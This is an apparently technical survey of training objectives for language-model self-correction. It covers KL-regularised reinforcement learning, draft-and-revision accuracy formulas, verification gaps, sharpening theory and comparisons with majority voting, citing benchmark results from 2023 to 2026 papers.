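# Training language models to correct themselves: the objectives and their theoretical justification

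## What a self-correction objective is and what its justification must show

Self-correction is when a language model revises its own output. A user can ask for it in a prompt, or a developer can train for it. A *self-correction objective* is the loss or reward that this training optimises to make the model's revised answers better than its first ones. Some of these objectives come with a mathematical argument for why optimising them should produce a model that fixes its mistakes. These arguments differ a good deal in how much they prove.

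### Policies and how developers train them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. Multiplying those probabilities along a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of that response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta$, the distribution over responses, is the *policy*.

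Developers can change a policy in two basic ways. In *maximum likelihood* training, also known as supervised learning, the developer collects example responses and adjusts $\theta$ to make them as probable as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best result is a policy that gives each response the same probability as the process that produced the examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy writes its own responses, a reward function $r$ scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, weights the maximum-likelihood update for each sampled response by its reward.

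For mathematics and code, the score is often an *oracle reward*, which a checker computes by comparing the model's answer with the correct answer $y^*$ and returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward is available during training but not after deployment, so a model that relied on it to decide when to revise would be unable to make that decision once deployed.

Reward alone can drag a policy into strange territory, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*, a cost proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and a fixed starting model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. For a single response the objective is then

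$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y,y^*)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One can work out the optimum exactly. Define $\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y,y^*)/\beta}/Z(x)$, with $Z(x)$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The objective rearranges to $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{opt}})$, which is largest when $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{opt}}$. With a 0-or-1 reward, the odds of a right answer therefore go up by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$ a model that was right half the time would be right about 88% of the time. (A response to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero. The optimum only reweights what the starting model could already write.)

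### Drafts and revisions

The *draft* is the model's first response, and a *revision* is a later response that the model writes with the draft as part of its input. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The problem is to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7, given that $n$ leaves remainder 2. In the draft, the model computes $4\cdot6\cdot8=192$ but gives the remainder as 1. The correct remainder is 3, since $192=27\cdot7+3$. The model then receives a stock instruction saying that the solution might contain an error. In the revision, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, gets 24, and answers 3.

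The model in that example would have received the same instruction if the draft had been right, so it had to work out for itself whether anything needed fixing. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this setting *intrinsic self-correction*, which means revision with no outside feedback at the time of use. Outside feedback includes results from running the code, searching the web or asking a person.

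In symbols, the model draws a draft $y_1\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ and then a revision $y_2\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_1,p)$, where $p$ is the instruction to revise. A natural objective, and the one from which Kumar and colleagues start, adds up the rewards of the two attempts:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_1,y^*)+r(y_2,y^*)\big]$$

The same policy writes both the draft and the revision, so any change to $\theta$ that improves revisions also changes the drafts the model has to revise. Much of the difficulty of training comes from this coupling.

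Both attempts can also occur within a single response. A reasoning model, which writes a long trace of working before its final answer, can reach an answer, note that it may be wrong and try again. Objectives for this case need a way to mark where a revision begins. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), for instance, classifies every step as an ordinary solution step, a step that flags the previous one as wrong, or a corrected version of a faulty step.

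### Measures

Five numbers describe how a model revises: the accuracy of the drafts, the accuracy of the revisions, the change in accuracy from draft to revision, the share of all problems whose answers go from wrong to right, and the share whose answers go from right to wrong. The change in accuracy equals the wrong-to-right share minus the right-to-wrong share.

Kumar and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, before any special training, to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of all problems, or about one in ten of those it first got wrong. It replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8% of all problems, or about three in ten of those it first got right.

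A difference of zero between accuracy before and after revision could mean that the model never changes its answers, or that it corrects as many as it spoils. The difference also depends on the starting accuracy. If 90% of drafts are right and revision spoils 5% of the right ones, the model has to correct 45% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same. The difference is a poor training target by itself because a policy can raise it by writing worse drafts.

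### Why anyone asked for a justification

By the summer of 2023 there were dozens of methods for getting language models to fix their output. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) surveyed them and described them in terms of three parts: a model that produces the output, a critic that gives feedback and a refiner that acts on it. In intrinsic self-correction, one network does all three jobs. The first research gap they listed was the lack of a theoretical justification for why these methods should work. They suggested starting from calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

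A couple of months later, Huang and colleagues cast doubt on whether models can correct themselves. They asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer to begin with. In their tests, models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems, and then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. Other wordings of the review prompt reduced the loss, in one case to half a point, but none raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

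Earlier papers had reported gains on the same benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues traced them to experimenters using the correct answers (oracle labels) to decide when to stop revising. That forces the right-to-wrong share to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the labels and dropped to 75.1% without them. Huang and colleagues attributed the failure to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They added that a review prompt gives a model no new information about the problem and may well push it off an answer that was already its best.

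That explanation allows for self-correction to succeed on other kinds of task. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked Mistral-7B to revise answers to questions that invite social stereotypes. On questions about age, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% without outside feedback. But an instruction not to rely on stereotypes describes what a good answer looks like, which "check your arithmetic" does not. The models were also often poor at identifying the less toxic of their own responses, so the improvement is weak evidence that they had recognised a mistake. The negative result of 2023 is best read as a result about reasoning tasks.

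### Three claims that a justification can make

An argument for a self-correction objective may establish any of three claims, and proving one does not prove the others.

- The optimum claim: the policy that maximises the objective behaves in the way its designers want.
- The training claim: actual training, from an actual starting model on finite data, gets to that policy or near it.
- The comparison claim: revising a draft yields more right answers than spending the same computation on fresh answers.

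The optimum claim is the easiest to prove, but it can still fail. The summed reward above has a maximum of 2, which a policy attains if it always answers correctly at first and then copies that answer. Such a model would be acceptable, but it never corrects itself, so the summed reward does not by itself favour learning to revise over learning to answer. Rewarding only the improvement, $r(y_2,y^*)-r(y_1,y^*)$, is worse, because a policy maximises it by always drafting a wrong answer and then correcting it.

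Kumar and colleagues identified two ways the training claim can fail. The first is *distribution shift*, in which a model trained on a fixed collection of mistakes gets better at repairing them, but its own drafts change during training and contain different mistakes. The second is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then doesn't change it. Their method, SCoRe, is designed to avoid both.

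The comparison claim is the easiest for papers to skip, since a revision takes at least one extra response and almost any use of extra responses helps. Huang and colleagues tested a form of debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise one another's answers. After two rounds, and nine responses, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, against 76.7% for a single answer, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The number of responses is a rough measure of computation, because the model must also read the draft to revise it. The way of choosing among fresh answers matters as well. A majority vote needs no checker, whereas counting a problem as solved if any one of nine answers is right implicitly assumes an oracle.

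Whether self-correction helps may also vary from case to case. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracked the chance of success over successive rounds of reflection on problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. The chance rose sharply for some attempts but stayed the same or fell for others.

### How much current models revise

Prompted revision works better now than it did in 2023, at least on suitable tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models by simply asking them to revise their answers. The gains were largest on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT. The table compares some of their results with the earlier figure for Gemini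 1.5 Flash. Each number is a percentage of all problems.

| Model and task | Draft | Revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition mathematics | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH reasoning tasks, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 | Stav and colleagues |
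| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 | Stav and colleagues |

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought revision might work, and that choice partly explains the contrast with 2023. They also compared each revision with only a single first answer, not several fresh ones, so they did not test the comparison claim.

Reasoning models often appear to reconsider their answer within a single response but seldom change it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models with 32 billion parameters each. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait" or "But".

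Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found much the same in eight models on mathematics. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Because these are percentages of passages rather than problems, a trace that restates its answer many times weighs heavily in them. A fairer measure is the gain in accuracy from the first candidate answer to the final one, which was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and took between 17% and 48% of the tokens.

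In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) excluded cases in which the first and later solutions were all correct. In the remaining cases, Qwen3-32B's later solutions on AIME 2025 undid a correct first solution 13.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one 7.1% of the time. This suggests a net loss, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small net gain. The two groups divide traces by different rules, which may explain part of the disagreement.

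Counting changed answers misses any repair that a model makes before it first states an answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) counted every revision of an earlier step or claim. Roughly 21–55% of responses from reasoning models contained at least one, against 3–15% of responses from comparable ordinary models. A correction is also a sign that something went wrong earlier, so raw correlations with accuracy are hard to interpret. Comparing traces on the same question helps. For one small reasoning model, traces with a self-correction were right 27 points more often than traces without one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) gives more reason for scepticism. It forced models to answer at each step of their reasoning, and in about half of the multiple-choice examples the forced answer never differed from the one the model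 gave without reasoning.

Planting errors in a model's solutions lets researchers test self-correction without depending on how often the model makes mistakes naturally. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) stopped each model 100 tokens into a solution, had another model insert an error, and let the first model continue. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems with the inserted error, compared with 96.4% without it. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Planted errors are probably easier to notice than a model's own. Even so, Llama's 43.1% means that a model can have a fair amount of this ability without being trained specifically to reason at length. All these counts of revision within a response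 come from open models, whose traces researchers can read, and the strongest closed models of late 2026 may behave differently.

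## Why a second attempt can be better than the first

A language model computes its draft from the prompt and some random numbers, so the draft should add no information about the right answer beyond what the model and the prompt already contain. The model still has the prompt when it writes the revision, so it isn't obvious why its second answer should be better than its first.

### What a draft cannot add

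Information theory makes the puzzle exact. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount, in bits, by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The randomness in sampling has nothing to do with the right answer $y^*$, so for anyone who has the prompt $x$ the draft $y_1$ contributes nothing:

$$I(y_1;y^*\mid x)=0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P(y^*\mid x,y_1)=P(y^*\mid x)$$

An ideal reasoner with the model's knowledge and unlimited computation would hold the same beliefs after reading the draft as before. (A draft from a different model could still help, because that model may know things the reader doesn't.)

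*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a general limit. The *reliability ceiling* of a task is $R^*=I(x;y^*)/H(y^*)$, where $H(y^*)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt. No model's output can carry a larger share of the information about the answer than $R^*$, because processing data can't create information. Extra context raises the ceiling only if it contains information about the answer that the prompt does not. A search result can contain such information, but a draft can't, and neither can a stock instruction to look for errors, unless someone issues it only when the draft is wrong, which is how oracle labels leaked the answer in the early experiments.

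On a mathematics problem, the highest achievable accuracy is already 1, since the problem statement determines the answer. A model that gets it wrong has all the information it needs but has failed to do the computation. The no-new-information argument is correct, but it rules out gains only for a reasoner that has already computed everything it could. Real models fall short of that in at least three ways.

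A second attempt can be better for several reasons. A model does a limited amount of work in each response. A draft stores intermediate results, so a revision can reuse the sound steps and concentrate on the doubtful one. (A longer first response would have the same advantage.) Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation takes far less work than finding the factors. Finally, sampling often fails to pick the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over thirty wrong answers, a single sample will be wrong 60% of the time, even though the right answer is twenty times as likely as any other.

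### The gain from rejecting a draft and trying again

The simplest model of a second attempt has the policy judge its draft and start afresh if it rejects it. Let $p$ be the probability that a response is right, $a$ the probability that the model accepts a right draft, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The final answer is right if the draft was right and the model accepted it, or if the model rejected the draft and the new sample is right:

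$$pa+\big[p(1-a)+(1-p)(1-b)\big]\,p\;=\;p+p(1-p)(a-b)$$

When a model resamples the drafts it rejects, its accuracy changes by $p(1-p)(a-b)$, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is right, and $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the model accepts a right draft and a wrong one. For example, if $p=0.6$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, then out of 100 drafts the model accepts, on average, 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones. It replaces the other 26 with fresh samples, of which 15.6 are right on average. Accuracy therefore rises by 9.6 points, from 60% to 69.6%.

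A second attempt raises expected accuracy if the model accepts right drafts more often than wrong ones, and lowers it if the model accepts wrong drafts more often. Accepting every draft or rejecting every draft leaves expected accuracy unchanged. With perfect judgment of drafts, the gain from one round is at most 25 percentage points, reached when first drafts are right half the time ($p=0.5$).

The formula treats every problem as equally hard. If instead the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, $p(1-p)$ is zero on each problem and better judgement cannot help. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates give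 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Iyengar also works out what happens with more samples. Draw $N$ responses, judge each one, submit a random accepted one, and count it as a failure if the model accepts none. With $s=pa+(1-p)b$ for the share of responses that the model accepts, the chance of success on a given problem is

$$\frac{pa}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big)$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $pa/s$, the fraction of accepted responses that are right. In the worked example that limit is 73.0%, so one resample already achieves most of the improvement possible with this judge. Further progress requires a better judge. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the related result that a sampling method's shortfall depends jointly on the generator's coverage of good responses and the verifier's quality.

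Asking the judge several times can also help, but how much depends on whether its errors are independent. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that a majority vote over $N$ independent runs of the same check is wrong with probability at most $e^{-N/18}$, provided that a single run is right at least two thirds of the time on every case. But errors are correlated across language models used as judges. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges. Voting among judges even lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with Iyengar's judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

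### When the revision uses the draft

A revision is not a fresh sample, because the model writes it with the rejected draft in view. Let $c$ be the chance that it is right after the model rejects a right draft, and $w$ the chance that it is right after the model rejects a wrong one. Accuracy becomes

$$p\,\big[a+(1-a)c\big]+(1-p)\,(1-b)\,w$$

The bracketed term is the confidence level and $(1-b)w$ is the critique score. These two rates govern repeated revision. Fresh sampling is the special case $c=w=p$. Reading the draft can raise or lower $w$. If it helps the model find the faulty step and $w$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy in the example rises from 69.6% to 73.6%. If the model tends to repeat the draft's mistake and $w$ drops to 0.3, accuracy falls to 63.6%.

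If a model ignores its first answer and samples again, it will on average spoil as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones. This holds however much the problems vary in difficulty, because the two attempts at each problem are interchangeable. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the early failures, did worse than this, spoiling over three times as many answers as it corrected. Either it rejected right answers more readily than wrong ones, or the first answer and the instruction to revise it made the second answer worse than a fresh one would have been.

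A rejection helps more when it comes with information about the error. Lu compared two search procedures for repairing small logic programs, neither of which used a neural network. One tried candidates in a fixed order and received only a verdict of right or wrong on each. The other also received an input on which the candidate failed, and skipped later candidates that failed on the same input. Both could solve the same problems, but for programs with eight inputs, the first needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average and the second needed 10.4. The reduction in total work was smaller, because the second procedure still inspected the skipped candidates locally. A model that can locate the error in its draft has a similar advantage over one that can only detect that there is an error, though its self-criticism is less reliable than Lu's checker, which was always right.

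### Sharpening: finding the answer the model already prefers

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that self-training can help without creating information because a model can hold knowledge that is hard to extract by sampling. They assume the model has a *self-reward*, a score it can compute for any response without outside help, and they call a training process *sharpening* if it shifts probability towards responses with a high self-reward. Their theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that the starting model gives to the whole response.

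Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be hard, so judging can be easier than producing even within a single model. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, A has two equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Picking the likeliest token at each step gives a response with probability 0.3, while the most probable response begins with B and has probability 0.4. In the worst case, finding the most probable response is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model.

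Here $y^\star(x)$ is the most probable response, which need not be the right answer $y^*$. A trained policy $\hat\pi$ is *$(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened* if it gives $y^\star(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. In practice, a $\delta$ below one half is enough, because picking the most likely token at each step then finds $y^\star(x)$.

The cost of sharpening depends on the *coverage coefficient*:

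$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the best response has probability 1/100 on every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100, and it takes about a hundred samples per prompt to draw that response. Because the coefficient averages inverse probabilities, a few prompts whose best response is very unlikely can dominate it. If the best response has probability one in a million on one prompt in a thousand, those prompts alone add 1,000 to the coefficient.

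Huang, Block and colleagues analyse a method that draws $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains on it by maximum likelihood. They prove that it yields an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened policy from a total number of samples of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose between and $\rho$ is the allowed chance of failure. The proof assumes that one of those policies reproduces the distribution of the selected responses exactly. They also prove a lower bound. For some classes of model, no algorithm that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities can do with fewer than order $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor. With $\delta$ fixed, the simple method is therefore about as good as any in the worst case.

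Reinforcement learning can sharpen a model too. With $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$ this cubes every probability. The model that gave 40% to the right answer and 2% to each of thirty wrong ones would then give the right answer 99.6%. The guarantee for this method requires the best response to be more likely than the runner-up by a fixed margin, but a version that explores unlikely responses can avoid the dependence on $C_{\text{cov}}$ for some classes of model.

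So far this section has covered only how probable a response is under the model. It is a separate assumption that more probable responses are more likely to be correct. Huang, Block and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing up to 50 responses per question from models such as Phi-3.5-Mini and Mistral-7B and keeping the most probable one. This always beat a single random sample, but it beat picking the most probable token at each step for only some pairs of model and task. It could do harm when the model was weak at the task, or when the most probable responses were short and contained no reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Training on the selected responses raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% relative to its starting level on MATH, but by only 2% on GSM8K. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

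If the answer a model scores highest is a common misconception, sharpening makes the model more likely to give it. The theory also doesn't cover a model with a draft in its context. A sharpened model gives its highest-scoring answer on the first attempt, so a revision has less to improve. The analysis supports revision only to the extent that revising works as a search for that answer.

### The verification gap

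Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure directly how much a model's own judgement is worth. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$, and let $f[w]$ be the distribution that results from reweighting its responses by scores from a verifier $g$, for example by discarding those below a threshold. The *verification gap* is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w])-J(f)$$

and self-improvement is the case $g=f$. For a judge that simply accepts or rejects, the gap on one problem works out to $p(1-p)(a-b)/s$. That is the gain from a single resample divided by the acceptance rate, or 13.0 points in the worked example. It is what the model would gain by resampling until it accepted something. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, here 40 points, and so comes to about 32%.

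Researchers drew 128 responses per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet had any instruction training, and had each model score its own responses once. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had no generation-verification gap with nearly all scoring methods, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. For a fixed generator, better verifiers widened the gap. It narrowed when the generator improved and the verifier stayed the same, presumably because a better generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

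The task mattered as much as the size of the model. On Natural Questions, which consists of factual questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time and its gap was under one point. Someone who doesn't know a fact is no better able to check it. On four-by-four sudoku, the same model solved 8.8% of puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had essentially no gap. A model still has to be able to check a sudoku, even though checking one is easy in the sense of complexity theory. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and the large gains from prompted revision on SAT problems in 2026 fit the same pattern.

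Song and colleagues then trained models on their own accepted answers and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer across many samples, so training had removed some rare right answers along with the wrong ones. Some of the apparent improvement in the first round came from models learning the required answer format, which is easy to mistake for better reasoning.

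### Good judges that cannot answer, and tasks that nobody can check

Sudoku shows that a model may fail to judge what is easy to judge. A model can also judge responses correctly but rarely produce a right one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study the score $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable training has made a response. They prove that this score can rank every right response above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ even though the total probability of a right response has grown by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the starting model almost never produced a right response, the trained one may still almost never produce one.

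One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. After training, a model with a billion parameters told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, but it generated no valid cycles. In the resampling formula, $a-b$ is close to 1 but $p$ is about zero, so the gain is also about zero. Accurate verification is therefore not enough for self-correction. The model must also sometimes produce a right answer, or be able to use its criticism to build one.

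For some tasks the trouble is that no fixed answer exists to be judged. Majumdar splits the distance between the reliability ceiling and 1 into a part that more context could remove and a part that nothing could:

$$1-R^*=\delta_r+\delta_u$$

Proofs and fully specified programs have neither $\delta_r$ nor $\delta_u$. Factual questions have only $\delta_r$, because looking up the missing fact would settle them, which is consistent with the tiny gap Song and colleagues found on Natural Questions. Creative writing has a positive $\delta_u$, since what counts as right depends on the reader. Revising from the same prompt can't reduce either term. This limit applies only to agreement with a particular target, so a second draft of a story can still be better than the first in ways that most readers would recognise but $R^*$ does not measure.

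### Fresh answers at equal cost

The most serious objection to revision is that the same computation might improve accuracy more if used for another method, such as majority voting. Voting works when the right answer is the model's most common one. In the worked example, if only one wrong answer is possible, a vote over five samples reaches 68.3% accuracy and a vote over seven reaches 71.0%. Voting does much better if the wrong samples are spread across many different answers. But if $p$ is 0.4 and the wrong samples mostly share one answer, accuracy falls towards zero as votes are added, while one round of accept-or-resample still adds 9.6 points.

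*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared prompted methods with majority voting at the same number of generated tokens. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, the model reflects on its mistakes and retries if it judges its answer wrong. Mirzaei added a forced version that always retries. Another test had the model pick the best of eight samples and compared its pick with the most common answer among the same eight. The table gives the difference from voting in percentage points.

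| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Picking instead of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −1.3 |

Across 36 comparisons, which also covered planning and debate, no method reliably beat voting and ten were reliably worse. At 7B, letting the model pick an answer barely hurt performance, but rewriting still hurt it noticeably. With ordinary Reflexion, the 1.5B model judged all its answers correct and so never retried, which is the case $a=b=1$.

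These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and nobody had trained them to revise. Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a verifier trained for the purpose did beat voting at the 7B scale. So the result is strong evidence against prompting a small model to reconsider, but only weak evidence about whether training it to do so would help.

Careful checking can also take a great deal of computation. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a step-by-step verifier wrote about as much text per problem as eight new solutions from Qwen3-14B, or nineteen counting the text it read. Of the answers it certified, 92 out of 105 were right, compared with 29 out of 35 for voting, a difference of under five percentage points on very few cases.

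Other recent comparisons also favour revision. *CoRefine* (2026) lets a model refine its answer repeatedly and uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. On AIME 2024, this method used about a fifth as many tokens as a vote over twenty samples and scored 90.0%, against 90.6% for the vote. On HMMT 2025, another school competition, it scored 11.7 points higher than the vote with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and nearly the same compute. HMMT 2025 has only thirty problems, so the difference is three or four problems.

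Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, had a model write many solutions, summarised the leading answers and the support for each, and had the model revise each solution once using that summary. The final vote matched or beat a plain vote over 256 samples with far fewer tokens. On HMMT 2025, the revision step raised the score from 25 to 28 out of 30. Because each revision drew on a summary of other attempts' answers, the method combines voting with revision, and the results don't show that a model gains from rereading its own draft alone.

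Whether many short attempts beat one long one may depend on how often separate attempts fail together. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two at the same total budget in a simplified mathematical model. Some failures are shared by all samples, so drawing more doesn't remove them, and others remain however long a single attempt runs. With a large budget, parallel sampling wins if the shared failures are rarer than those that remain in a long attempt. In the worked cases, sampling did better when the correlation between attempts was 0 or 0.2, and a single long attempt did better when it was 0.5 or 0.8. Iyengar likewise found no fixed way of dividing a budget between sampling and checking that was good everywhere, since every rule tested lost at least 2.5 points to the best allocation in some setting.

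Training can also affect how much a model gains from combining its attempts. *SPIRAL* (2026) trains a model both to search for solutions and to combine several of its own attempts into a better one. Under majority voting, this model did about as well as one trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It did substantially better than the GRPO model when both could read and merge their attempts over several rounds, and merging scaled better than voting as the number of attempts grew.

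## How accuracy changes over repeated revisions

When a model revises its answer repeatedly, accuracy might keep rising, level off or fall. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predict which will happen from two rates, both measurable in a single round of revision.

### The recursion and its limit

The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer is still right after revision. The critique score, CS, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. An answer that is right after round $t$ was either right before and survived, or wrong before and got fixed, so

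$$\mathrm{Acc}_t=\mathrm{CL}\cdot\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}+\mathrm{CS}\cdot(1-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1})$$

Suppose CL and CS are the same in every round. Setting $\mathrm{Acc}_t=\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}$ gives the one accuracy that revision leaves unchanged:

$$L=\frac{\mathrm{CS}}{1-\mathrm{CL}+\mathrm{CS}}$$

Subtracting $L$ from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the distance from $L$ by $\mathrm{CL}-\mathrm{CS}$, which gives

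$$\mathrm{Acc}_t=L-(\mathrm{CL}-\mathrm{CS})^t\,(L-\mathrm{Acc}_0)$$

With CL at 0.9 and CS at 0.3, for example, the limit is 75%, and each round multiplies the distance to it by 0.6. A model that starts at 50% reaches 60%, 66% and 69.6% over the first three rounds. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Convergence is faster when $\mathrm{CL}-\mathrm{CS}$ is smaller. (If CS were larger than CL, accuracy would alternate between above and below the limit, but Yang and colleagues find that CL is larger in practice.) With an oracle that stops the model from changing right answers, CL is 1 and accuracy approaches 100% for any positive CS.

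The change in accuracy in one round is $(1-\mathrm{CL}+\mathrm{CS})(L-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1})$, so revision helps exactly when accuracy is below the limit. The same condition can be written as

$$\frac{\mathrm{CS}}{1-\mathrm{CL}}>\frac{\mathrm{Acc}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}}$$

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derive this inequality independently. Reitich notes that the right-hand side is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

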